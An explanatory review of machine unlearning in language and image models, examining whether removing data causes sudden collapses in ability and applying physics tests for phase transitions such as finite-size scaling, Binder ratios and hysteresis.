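# Abrupt thresholds in machine unlearning, and whether trained neural networks change suddenly in general

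## What machine unlearning is and what can be varied

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen data or knowledge. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) divides the reasons for doing this into two groups. Owners of private or copyrighted data may demand its removal, as the European Union's privacy law entitles people to do, and developers may want to correct a model that has learned something toxic, outdated or dangerous. Removal tends to damage the model's other abilities. In some experiments this damage grows gradually as researchers remove more, while in others the model keeps working for a while and then fails within a single step. The model may then have crossed a threshold comparable to the freezing of water, or it may have declined gradually but too fast for the measurements to show.

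Tang and Khanna (2026) recorded one such failure in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*. They took the language model Llama-2-7B, further trained on BBC news articles, and removed four batches of articles in succession. After each removal they asked the model about articles it should still know and scored the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0 to 1. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that a model of this kind scores about 0.55 before any removal, in *MUSE*, the benchmark that supplied the articles. Tang and Khanna's model scored 0.473 after the first removal, 0.415 after the second, 0.103 after the third and 0.061 after the fourth. In another run they gave one term of the training objective about three times the weight, and the score stayed between 0.405 and 0.441 throughout. Four points from one run are too few to show whether there was a threshold.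 The third batch may have been unusually difficult, although the score did not collapse in the other run, which used the same batches.

### Training, and what undoing it would mean

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Llama-2-7B has about seven billion. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network performs. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the training text. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step calculates the direction in which changing each weight would reduce the loss, then moves all the weights slightly that way. One step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

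Large models are first pre-trained on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the pre-trained weights on a much smaller dataset. Most unlearning methods for large models are a form of fine-tuning with an objective that rewards forgetting.

An unlearning request divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence on the model should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the goal as U(M, D_f) ≈ A(D_r), where M is the trained model, D_f the forget set and D_r the retain set. The unlearning procedure U should return roughly the model that the original training algorithm A would have produced from the retain set alone.

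An unlearned model can meet this standard and still answer some questions about the forgotten material. A model that never saw a news article can answer some questions about it from general knowledge or by a lucky guess. When Lee and colleagues trained a reference model for MUSE without the forget articles, it scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about them, against 63.9 for the model that had seen them. An unlearned model that scores zero is therefore too far below the reference model to meet the standard.

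Retraining from scratch on the retain set meets the standard by definition, and for a small classifier it may be sensible. For large models it usually takes too much compute. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) puts a single retraining of the image generator Stable Diffusion v2 at roughly 150,000 GPU-hours. Developers may also have to retrain repeatedly, because deletion requests keep arriving. The MUSE paper gives the example of Alice, who asks for deletion, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. European law allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot wait and handle both together. Someone also has to find the data before it can be removed, which Liu compares to looking for every Harry Potter reference in a trillion tokens.

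One older scheme reduces the computation needed by splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. An unlearning request then requires retraining only the model that was trained on the relevant data. Liu points out that what researchers know about scaling is a reason not to split the data of large models this way. That leaves approximate methods, which start from the finished model and offer no guarantee.

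Researchers still need a retrained model to compare with, and they usually get one by adding the knowledge themselves. They fine-tune a model on known material, unlearn part of it, and then repeat the fine-tuning without that part. The TOFU benchmark uses biographies of 200 fictitious authors, and MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. Because the fine-tuning is short, repeating it takes little compute, but it also means that the model learned the material late and briefly. Liu considers fine-tuning data much more tractable to unlearn than pre-training data, so a critical amount found on TOFU may not hold for facts that appeared thousands of times in pre-training.

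### The main families of method

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. It computes the loss on the forget set and reverses the sign of the training step, θ ← θ + η∇L(θ), so the model gets steadily worse at predicting that material. The loss has no upper limit, and the objective has no built-in stopping point.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed NPO, a gentler objective that compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. If p is the probability the current model gives to a forget-set answer and p₀ is the frozen copy's probability, the penalty is proportional to log(1 + (p/p₀)^β). Once p is well below p₀, this expression is almost flat, so the push to lower p further fades. As the constant β goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Tang and Khanna's chain of removals used SimNPO, a variant without the frozen copy, as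 its base method. They added a term that drives the model's internal representations of the forget articles away from those of the retained ones. The run that collapsed and the run that did not differed in the weight on this term.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes it as steering the activations for forget data, at an intermediate layer, towards a random target, which lowers the model's confidence in its next words and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. RMU also includes a second term that keeps the activations on harmless text near their original values. The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a project on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

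Random labelling trains the model further on the forget examples using ordinary gradient descent, but with random labels in place of the true ones. The model's predictions on those examples drift towards uniform guessing.

Any of these can carry an extra term that protects the retain set, making the full objective the forget loss plus λ times a retain loss. Xu and colleagues, for instance, combine gradient ascent with either ordinary descent on the retain set or a penalty for deviating from the original model's outputs on that set. Results for "gradient ascent" can therefore come from quite different procedures, and the value of λ may determine whether a model collapses.

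### How researchers score the result

Experimenters measure forgetting by giving the model the opening of a forget-set text and comparing its continuation with the real one, or by asking questions about the content. Some also test whether an outsider could tell from the model's loss that the text had been in the training data. Utility is how well the model still performs on everything it was not meant to forget. Experimenters usually measure it with questions about the retain set and general benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

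Neither measure is very informative alone. On the MUSE news articles, gradient ascent without a retain term lowered the score on forget questions to 0, but it also lowered the score on retain questions from 55.2 to 0. Adding a penalty for departing from the original outputs kept the retain score at 44.8, but the model still scored 50.2 on the forget questions, far above the retrained model's 33.1.

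Composite scores can hide this, so a search for thresholds needs separate curves for forgetting and utility. After four removals, Tang and Khanna found retain scores of 0.298 for plain SimNPO and 0.410 for SimNPO with their extra term at full weight. Their combined score, a harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, differed less, at 0.460 and 0.489, because plain SimNPO had also forgotten more. They also note that their forgetting score rewards any failure to reproduce the answer, including gibberish.

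Relearning is brief further training after unlearning, used to test whether the forgotten material comes back. The training data may be a sample of the forget set, or it may be benign, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines as not overlapping with the material whose return is being tested. In an example from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), a model had unlearned the books of an invented author, including "The Whisper of Hearts", and rambled about mathematics when asked for her titles. After 30 steps of fine-tuning, it answered "The Whispering Heart". The experimenters did not count this as a recovery because the title was inexact, but some information about the title had clearly survived.

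Larger tests gave similar results. Tang and Khanna fine-tuned unlearned models on 40 of the 400 forget examples. Within 32 steps, a model unlearned with plain SimNPO had closed 53% of the gap to the original model, while one unlearned with NPO had hardly recovered. Xu and colleagues used a mild form of gradient ascent to lower a model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 71.0%, and one round of fine-tuning on that set restored it to about 77%. They also found cases where scores on both the forget and retain sets had collapsed, and relearning restored both. A sudden fall in a score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden loss of information, because the knowledge may still be in the weights and only the last stages of the computation may be disrupted.

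### Five quantities that experiments increase

A threshold is always a threshold in something. Studies of unlearning and related changes increase one or more of the following:

- The size of the forget set, meaning how much a single request removes. Zhang and colleagues went from 1% of the TOFU authors to 90%.
- The number of successive requests, each starting from the model that the last one left. This is continual unlearning, and *FIT to Forget* (2026) follows it through 100 requests.
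- The strength or length of the update: the learning rate, the number of steps, or the weight of the forget term against the retain term. Xu and colleagues doubled the learning rate from 3 to 6 millionths, for example.
- The size of the model, in weights.
- The size of the original training set, from which the network learned in the first place.

A jump along one of these is not evidence of a jump along another. Lee and colleagues showed this for the first two when they made an image generator forget twelve concepts, such as artistic styles. When they removed the concepts one after another, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything. When they went back to the original weights and removed all twelve together, it kept far more of its other abilities. The amount forgotten was the same, so the collapse must have come from the sequence of updates. *De-attribute to Forget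 for LLM Unlearning* (2026) attributes the greater difficulty of sequences to errors that are too small to matter in one round but can add up over several.

However, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that a method removed four topics one after another with little loss of general ability, and that the first three were still fully suppressed after the fourth was removed.

Few experiments isolate their variable well. *RapidUn* (2025) comes close for the size of the forget set. It compares 10, 20, 40 and 80 forget examples over three random seeds, with 120 retain examples and all other settings fixed, and its method's performance on ordinary text stays stable across that range. A chain of requests increases several things at once. Each removal in Tang and Khanna's chain added another batch of articles and another full round of updates, so the drop at the third removal could reflect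 the number of requests, the total amount forgotten or the total length of training.

Increasing the update length alone can be enough to eliminate recall. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), gradient ascent on a fixed forget set left recall of planted strings near 0.87 at an update length of 100 and at exactly zero from 400 onwards. There were no measurements between 100 and 400, so the decline could have been steep but smooth rather than abrupt.

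A true phase transition should get sharper as the system grows, so model size is a useful thing to vary, but the results so far are inconsistent. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) finds about the same degree of forgetting at every size, with larger models keeping more of their utility. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, a 7-billion-weight model lost performance distinctly as the forget set grew from 5% to 20% of the data, while a 13-billion-weight model stayed fairly flat. But in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), also on such models, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3-VL model kept 93.68% accuracy on retained people and the 8-billion-weight model only 64.03%, although the larger one had also forgotten more. These comparisons show how much damage a given procedure does at each size, not how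 sharp the transition is, and even the pattern of damage does not carry over reliably from one architecture to another.

Unlike the other four, the size of the original training set can be studied without any unlearning, by training networks on more or less data. It matters for unlearning because the ideal result is a model retrained on only the retain set. Suppose a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a general rule, and a request shrinks the retain set below that number. The retrained model would then lack the rule, so an unlearned model that suddenly lost it would be matching its target.

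## What counts as a phase transition in a neural network

In physics, a phase transition occurs when a small change in conditions switches a whole material from one kind of behaviour, or regime, to another, as when water freezes or a magnet loses its magnetism. The condition that an experimenter varies, such as temperature, is the control parameter, and its value when the regime changes is the critical value. The order parameter is a measured quantity that shows which regime the material is in. For a magnet, it is the magnetisation, meaning how far the atoms' own small magnets, called spins, point the same way. In an unlearning experiment, the control parameter might be the number of articles removed and the order parameter the score on retained articles. However, a steep fall in that score is not enough to make the change a phase transition.

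Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, divides phase transitions into two kinds. At a first-order transition, the order parameter (magnetisation, in a magnet) jumps. For example, when the magnetic field around a cold magnet reverses, the magnetisation switches from a positive value to an equally large negative one as the field passes zero. At a continuous transition, the order parameter doesn't jump, but it still changes abruptly. As a magnet cools through its critical temperature T_c, its magnetisation rises from zero. In the simplest theory, the magnetisation just below T_c is √(3(T_c − T)/T_c), so cooling the magnet to 1% below T_c already gives about 17% of full magnetisation.

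Measurements can show that a continuous transition is approaching, because the magnet's fluctuations and its response to a weak field become very large near the critical value. A first-order transition may occur without any such signal.

### Why the size of the system matters

Strictly speaking, no finite system can have a phase transition. Kadanoff's argument uses the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Each arrangement of the spins has a probability proportional to e^(−H/T), where H is its energy and T the temperature. The sum of e^(−H/T) over all arrangements determines the magnet's average properties. A finite grid has finitely many arrangements, and a finite sum of smooth positive terms is smooth, so these properties cannot jump. Only an infinite sum can produce a true discontinuity. Physicists were slow to agree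 on this, and at a meeting in 1937 the chairman held a vote on whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition.

Real magnets and neural networks are finite, so researchers can only observe the change getting steeper as the system grows. In a grid with few spins, the magnetisation passes gradually through zero as the field reverses. With more spins, the curve steepens until it looks like a jump.

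Finite-size scaling turns this steepening into a quantitative test. The lecture notes *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011) demonstrate it with simulations of the Ising model on square grids of side L. In an infinite grid, the distance over which spins influence each other grows as |t|^(−ν) near the critical temperature T_c, where t = (T − T_c)/T_c and ν is a constant called a critical exponent. In a finite grid this distance cannot exceed L, so the transition spreads over a range of temperatures whose width is proportional to L^(−1/ν). For the two-dimensional Ising model ν is 1, so doubling the side of the grid halves the width.

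The theory also predicts the shape of the curves. Any quantity Q that becomes singular at the transition should follow

Q(t, L) = L^(κ/ν) g(t L^(1/ν)),

where κ is the exponent for that quantity and g is the same function at every size. If an experimenter rescales both axes accordingly, the curves for different sizes should fall on top of one another, which physicists call data collapse. The susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnetisation fluctuates, has an exponent of 7/4 in this model, so its peak should rise about 3.4-fold each time L doubles. In the simulations the rescaled susceptibility curves do nearly coincide close to T_c.

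The Binder ratio, ⟨m⁴⟩/⟨m²⟩², provides a further check that does not require knowing the exponents. Here m is the order parameter and the brackets denote averages over many measurements. When the ratio is plotted against temperature, the curves for different system sizes cross close to the critical temperature. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) notes that if the curves do not cross at a common point, the change may be only a crossover. It also describes how the distribution of measurements distinguishes the two kinds of transition. Near a first-order transition the measurements form two clusters, because the system can be in either state, while at a continuous one they form a single cluster.

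### Finite-size scaling applied to networks

Bi, Zhang and colleagues ran these checks in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), using small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with p hours. Networks given this task often memorise the training examples first and much later learn a rule that also works on new sums. Researchers call this late change grokking. The control parameter was the fraction of the p² possible sums that the network trained on. The system size was p, and the network itself stayed the same.

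Bi and colleagues computed their order parameter from the network's activations on sums it had not trained on. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the activations' variation along their five directions of greatest variation to that along all other directions. Earlier work had found that networks reorganise their activations into a more structured form when they grok, which raises this ratio. The order parameter therefore tracks the change inside the network, unlike test accuracy, which measures only its answers.

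They trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 prime values of p and 10 training fractions, changing only the random seed within each group. The seed determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. As p increased, the change became steeper and the peak in the variation between seeds kept growing. A power law, which grows without limit, fitted the peaks clearly better than a curve that levels off. Curves of a Binder-type quantity crossed near a training fraction of 0.39.

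A second set of runs used larger primes, up to 397, and training fractions 0.01 apart around the transition. The spread of the crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019, and the power law's advantage increased.

This is good evidence against a smooth crossover in this one task, but the values of p span less than a factor of ten, and the comparison included only one formula for a curve that levels off. The estimated critical fraction also rose from 0.390 in the first set of runs to 0.418 in the second, a change larger than the spread within the second set. Bi and colleagues leave open whether the transition is first-order or continuous. At the two largest primes the Binder-type quantity became negative, as it can at a first-order transition, but the 50 networks still formed one cluster.

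It is less clear what should count as size in other networks. Bi and colleagues avoided the number of weights because changing a network's width or depth may produce a different kind of system instead of a larger version of the same one. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) also used p, with training time as the control parameter across 350 training runs. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) used the number of neurons in Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recover them from partial cues. As the experimenters added patterns, recall broke down more sharply in larger networks. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) used the size of the training dataset.

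The critical value can also move as the system grows. In *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025), the control parameter was the strength of the input. The steepness of the change grew as N^α with the network size N, while its location moved towards zero as N^(−β). If α and β were equal, a larger network would only squeeze the same curve into a smaller range. But α was greater than β, so the change also became sharper relative to the input strength at which it occurred.

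### Crossovers, steep curves and numerical blow-ups

A crossover is a fast but smooth change that does not sharpen as the system grows. At a single size, it can look exactly like a phase transition because both can produce an S-shaped curve. For example, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) climbs from 10% to 90% of its full height over a distance of about 4.4/k. When k is large and the measurements are far apart, they may all fall on the flat parts of the curve, so the graph looks like a step. Bi and colleagues criticise the common practice of fitting such a curve to one training run and declaring a transition.

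A numerical blow-up has a different cause, a training step that is too large. In a network with a single weight w and the loss ½aw², where a is a positive constant, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. If ηa is below 2, w shrinks towards zero, where the loss is lowest. If ηa is above 2, each step overshoots zero by more than the last. With a = 1 and 50 steps, a learning rate of 1.9 leaves w at about 0.5% of its starting size, while 2.1 makes it about 117 times larger.

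This threshold is very sharp, but the system has only one weight, so the sharpness cannot come from many parts changing together. The explosion disappears if an experimenter cuts the learning rate and takes proportionally more steps, whereas a loss of ability that depends on where training takes the weights would remain. Gradient ascent on the same loss multiplies w by 1 + ηa at each step, so the weight grows exponentially at any learning rate. There is therefore no critical value, although the growth can look sudden on an ordinary graph.

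However, a threshold in step size can sometimes pass the tests for a phase transition. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) studied a simplified model of learning and found that Binder curves for different matrix sizes crossed at a single critical step size. If a threshold depends on the learning rate, that is a reason to check for a blow-up, but the threshold may still be a phase transition.

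### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

A score can also make a gradual change in a network look sudden. Researchers have debated this mainly about abilities that seem to appear abruptly as language models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. As scale increases, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. They call this change a phase transition.

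One example from Wei and colleagues is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations (in a model with 13 billion weights). For LaMDA models, the jump came at about 10²³ operations (68 billion weights). The threshold thus differed between model families, and Wei and colleagues accept that better training data, for instance, could lower the scale at which an ability appears.

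They use "phase transition" more loosely than physicists do. Model scale is already the control parameter, so it cannot also serve as the system size. To test whether the jump sharpens as the system grows, researchers would need to enlarge something else.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers is p^L. For a 20-token answer this gives:

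| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 leaves the model failing almost every question, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the share of questions it answers correctly from 12% to 82%, even though the number of wrong tokens has fallen steadily. Likewise, an unlearning method that lowered per-token accuracy on retained material from 0.99 to 0.90 would appear to destroy the model's knowledge on a test that counted only exact answers.

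Longer answers make the curve steeper, but this is not the sharpening that physicists look for. If ε is the error rate per token and L is the number of tokens in the answer, the share of correct answers is close to e^(−Lε) when ε is small. Doubling L halves both the error rate at which the score falls and the width of the fall, so the curve keeps its shape on a rescaled axis. In the input-strength study's terms, α equals β, so the fall does not get narrower relative to its location.

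Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers four or five digits long, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with scale. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smaller models were above chance. A smaller test can miss this, because a model with 0.1% accuracy will usually score zero on 100 questions.

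"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scores. One required the output to match the target text exactly, and the other gave credit only when the model assigned its highest probability to the correct option. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when its results were rescored with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The paper also produced jumps where nobody had reported any, using small networks that compress images. These networks reconstructed pictures gradually better as they got larger, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

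Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that exact matching might disguise gradual improvement, and found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models while the usual scores stayed flat. They still considered the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right. This reply is weaker than it seems, because picking the option with the highest probability also creates a threshold. A shift in the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

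### What the argument leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score is poor evidence of a jump in the model, though they say their work does not rule out abrupt changes in models. Their formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they acknowledge is false. It also assumes that the accuracy per token changes smoothly, which could fail to hold for a particular skill. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

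*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a possible counterexample. It describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard type of language model, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing the score would not let a model with too few layers solve the task. But layers can only be added in whole numbers, so a jump in performance when one layer is added does not by itself show a phase transition.

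A threshold in a score can also matter for its own sake. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail score but gradually under a finer one. For some purposes, the pass-or-fail score is the relevant one. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, and a model that reproduces only nine digits of a ten-digit phone number has not revealed a working number. A pass-or-fail score can therefore show when a model stops leaking phone numbers, but finding out whether the model's knowledge vanished at that point requires a continuous score.

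### Jumps that survive a continuous measure

Recent work has focused on differences between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes on addition problems of length up to 35, then tested them on problems of length 40. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, because some networks had learned to handle longer problems and others had not. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average result and the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually. In a similar experiment on counting, performance rose almost linearly with model size for one random seed and jumped suddenly for another.

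The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the highest loss on any token in the answer. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies never learned the answer format and scored near zero, while the others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The loss on these questions also formed two clusters, but the loss on all the training text formed only one.

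These results suggest that a continuous measure doesn't always smooth out a jump. They also weaken the idea that an ability appears at one fixed size. Zhao and colleagues did find a sudden change at the lower limit, where the successful cluster first appeared once a network had three layers or two attention heads (components that draw information from other positions in the text) per layer. Above that limit, the chance of success grew gradually.

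Physicists expect two clusters near a first-order transition, and in a finite system the balance between them also shifts gradually. The experiments are therefore compatible with a transition but cannot confirm one, because model size was again the control parameter.

Abrupt change can also happen within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten seeds at each size. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between two saved versions of the model. The timing varied with the seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it.

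Probability is a continuous measure, but it can still make a change look more sudden than it is. The probability of the correct token is a logistic function, which is S-shaped, of that token's advantage over all the others combined in the model's internal scores. If this advantage rises steadily from −8 to −4, the probability rises only from 0.03% to 1.8%, which looks flat on a graph. The loss falls from 8 to 4 over the same interval, so a plot of the loss would show the progress.

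Two further results from Baherwani and colleagues are harder to explain with this objection. They copied attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each part of the text, from the version just after a jump into the version just before it. This recovered most of the gain, so something relevant had changed inside the model between the two versions. In an artificial task, the loss itself also stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply, and each drop coincided with the model learning one part of the rule.

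Some aspects of a model are predictable despite variation between seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs of Pythia models and found that language modelling was largely stable and performance on standard tests was predictable. An average over many questions can be stable even when individual skills appear at different times in different runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

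### Five tests for a claimed threshold

Five tests help distinguish these possibilities. Some apply to any steep curve, but the fourth applies only to phase transitions and the fifth mainly to first-order ones.

1. Use a continuous measure. Experimenters should report the loss on the relevant material alongside any pass-or-fail score. If the loss changes smoothly while the score jumps, the threshold lies in the scoring. They should also look at individual skills or questions, because an average over many small jumps at different points can be smooth.

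2. Sample densely near the jump. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. Nothing in the last gap, a 26-fold increase, was open to measurement, so any change within it would have looked like a step. Bi and colleagues dealt with this problem by running their second set of experiments in the region where the first had found the change. The test set also has to be large enough to detect low but nonzero scores.

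3. Repeat the experiment with several seeds. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, warn that performance on a single training set of a given size may be far from typical, and recommend averaging over many sets. For unlearning, this means varying which examples the method removes as well as the random seed. The individual results matter too, since an average can hide two clusters. Viering and Loog add that the best training settings can depend strongly on the amount of data. A jump may therefore mean only that fixed settings have stopped working well.

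4. Check whether the change sharpens with size. This needs at least three system sizes and a control parameter that is separate from size. The width of the change should shrink relative to its location, and a Binder-type quantity should cross at a common value. In unlearning, model size is the obvious candidate for the system size, although the objection that a larger network may be a different kind of system applies there as well.

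5. Reverse the direction of change. At a first-order transition the system can remain in its old state after the critical value has passed, so the jump comes at one value on the way up and another on the way down. This is hysteresis, and the Ising simulations show why it occurs. Below the critical temperature, a small grid occasionally flips from mostly up to mostly down. To do so it must pass through mixed arrangements of higher energy, and in a larger grid that energy is higher still, so flips are rarer. A large magnet can therefore keep its old direction for some time after the field has reversed. For a network, the experimenter would increase the strength of unlearning until an ability disappears, then reduce it again starting from the damaged weights, and note where the ability returns. A gap between the two values could also mean that training had too little time to catch up, so the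 experimenter should repeat the loop more slowly and see whether the gap closes. The test does not work when every network trains from scratch, as in the grokking experiments, because those networks have no earlier state to remain in.

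## How unlearning behaves as the amount to be forgotten grows

If a model can forget only up to a critical amount, its utility should hardly change until the forget set or the number of requests reaches that amount, and then collapse. Locating the critical amount would require measuring utility at many closely spaced amounts, with several seeds at each. The evidence for a critical amount comes from coarser sweeps. One has accuracy at only two amounts, and several have a single run at each amount. Utility collapses in some of these sweeps and declines gradually in others.

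The MUSE benchmark made the amount to be forgotten part of standard testing in 2024. It scored methods on larger removals and on successive ones, and existing methods did badly on both.

### Enlarging a single request

*ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports measurements at seven amounts, from 10 to 1,000 forgotten facts. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, stayed close to 13.1 up to 100 facts, then rose to 13.25 at 200, 13.77 at 500 and 14.25 at 1,000. Beyond 100 facts, the increase per additional fact shrank, from about 0.0020 between 100 and 200 facts to 0.0017 between 200 and 500 and 0.0010 between 500 and 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, the natural choice for such a range, the curve still looks flat at first and then seems to take off.

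Specificity, a score for how well the model keeps related facts it should still know, fell from 20.6 when 10 facts were unlearned to 14.9 at 50 and 12.2 at 1,000. Most of the loss came at the beginning, which is the opposite of what a threshold would produce, although the score at 10 facts is uncertain by about 4.9 either way. Forgetting also became less complete, as a score for how much of the forgotten facts remained rose from 0.5 at 100 facts to 6.7 at 1,000. The damage was still mild at 1,000 facts, so on this dataset the method does not collapse below that amount.

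*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, the study of image-and-text models, found that as the forget set grew from 5% to 20% of the data, forgetting improved and utility declined for every method tested. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, kept the highest utility even at 20%, while NPO was the most aggressive. Since NPO is meant to be gentler than gradient ascent, training on the retain set may matter more than the choice of forgetting objective.

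More forget examples can also make unlearning work better. *RapidUn* tested methods for stopping a model from responding to planted trigger phrases, and every method succeeded more often as the number of forget examples rose from 10 to 80. The extra examples gave the methods more information about the same unwanted behaviour, without adding anything new to remove. "Forget-set size" can therefore mean how much the model must forget, as in ZeroUnlearn, or how well the examples describe a fixed target.

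### Collapse from too few examples

When the target is fixed, a method given too little data can wreck a network. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They then used several methods to remove one whole class, supplying from one to all 5,000 of its images.

One of the methods, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), shrinks a weight if its estimated importance for the forget images is more than α times its estimated importance for the full training data. Muizz and colleagues scored each result by its distance from a retrained network, which is the gap in accuracy on the retained classes plus the gap on the forgotten class. SSD's distance was 0.29 percentage points with all the images and 89.85 with five. A variant that needs no labels had a distance of 67.07 with five images and 0.09 with 100.

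Most of that distance came from damage to the retained classes. For certain target classes and forget-set sizes, the two methods cut accuracy on the retained classes by more than 85 points. Muizz and colleagues' method, UnAct, was never more than 2.45 points below the retrained network in 125 runs across three datasets. It ranks the network's late-layer units by how strongly they respond to the forget images and weakens a fixed fraction of them, so the size of the edit does not depend on the number of images. SSD's rule does not limit how many weights it selects, so it can select far too many if a few images give a poor estimate of importance.

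The choice of α does not explain the failure. Muizz and colleagues chose the best α for each forget-set size from the range that SSD's inventors had reported, using the retrained network as a guide, and the distance with five images was still 87.5. They also found that, depending on the class, SSD tended either to destroy the network or to leave the target class largely intact. An average over classes would hide these two outcomes. All the runs used one random seed, so it is unclear whether the same class would always have the same outcome.

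This is a steep change with forget-set size, but any critical value would be the minimum number of examples a method needs, not the maximum amount a model can forget.

### Four requests in a row

Most of the collapses occur when removal requests are made one after another. In the run by Tang and Khanna that collapsed at the third of four requests, the retain scores after the first two were 0.473 and 0.415. A straight line through those scores gives 0.357 at the third request, but the measured score was 0.103, about 0.25 lower.

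The same calculation for their other two chains errs in the opposite direction:

| Weight of the added term | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3, predicted | Request 3, measured | Request 4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SimNPO) | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.337 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| 0.3 | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.357 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.387 | 0.441 | 0.410 |

The two chains that did not collapse at the third request gained slightly there, by 0.008 and 0.036. The collapse is much larger than these fluctuations, so a steady decline with ordinary noise describes it poorly.

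Tang and Khanna conclude that weakening the added term makes the erosion worse, but removing it altogether did less harm than weakening it. If the term simply protected the model, the chain with a weight of 0.3 should have ended between the other two. Perhaps a chain occasionally collapses by chance, in which case the results of repeated runs at the same weight would form two clusters. Tang and Khanna repeated a single-request experiment on the TOFU biographies with three seeds, and its combined score varied by less than 0.01 between seeds. They did not report this variation for the chains, where small differences have more opportunity to build up.

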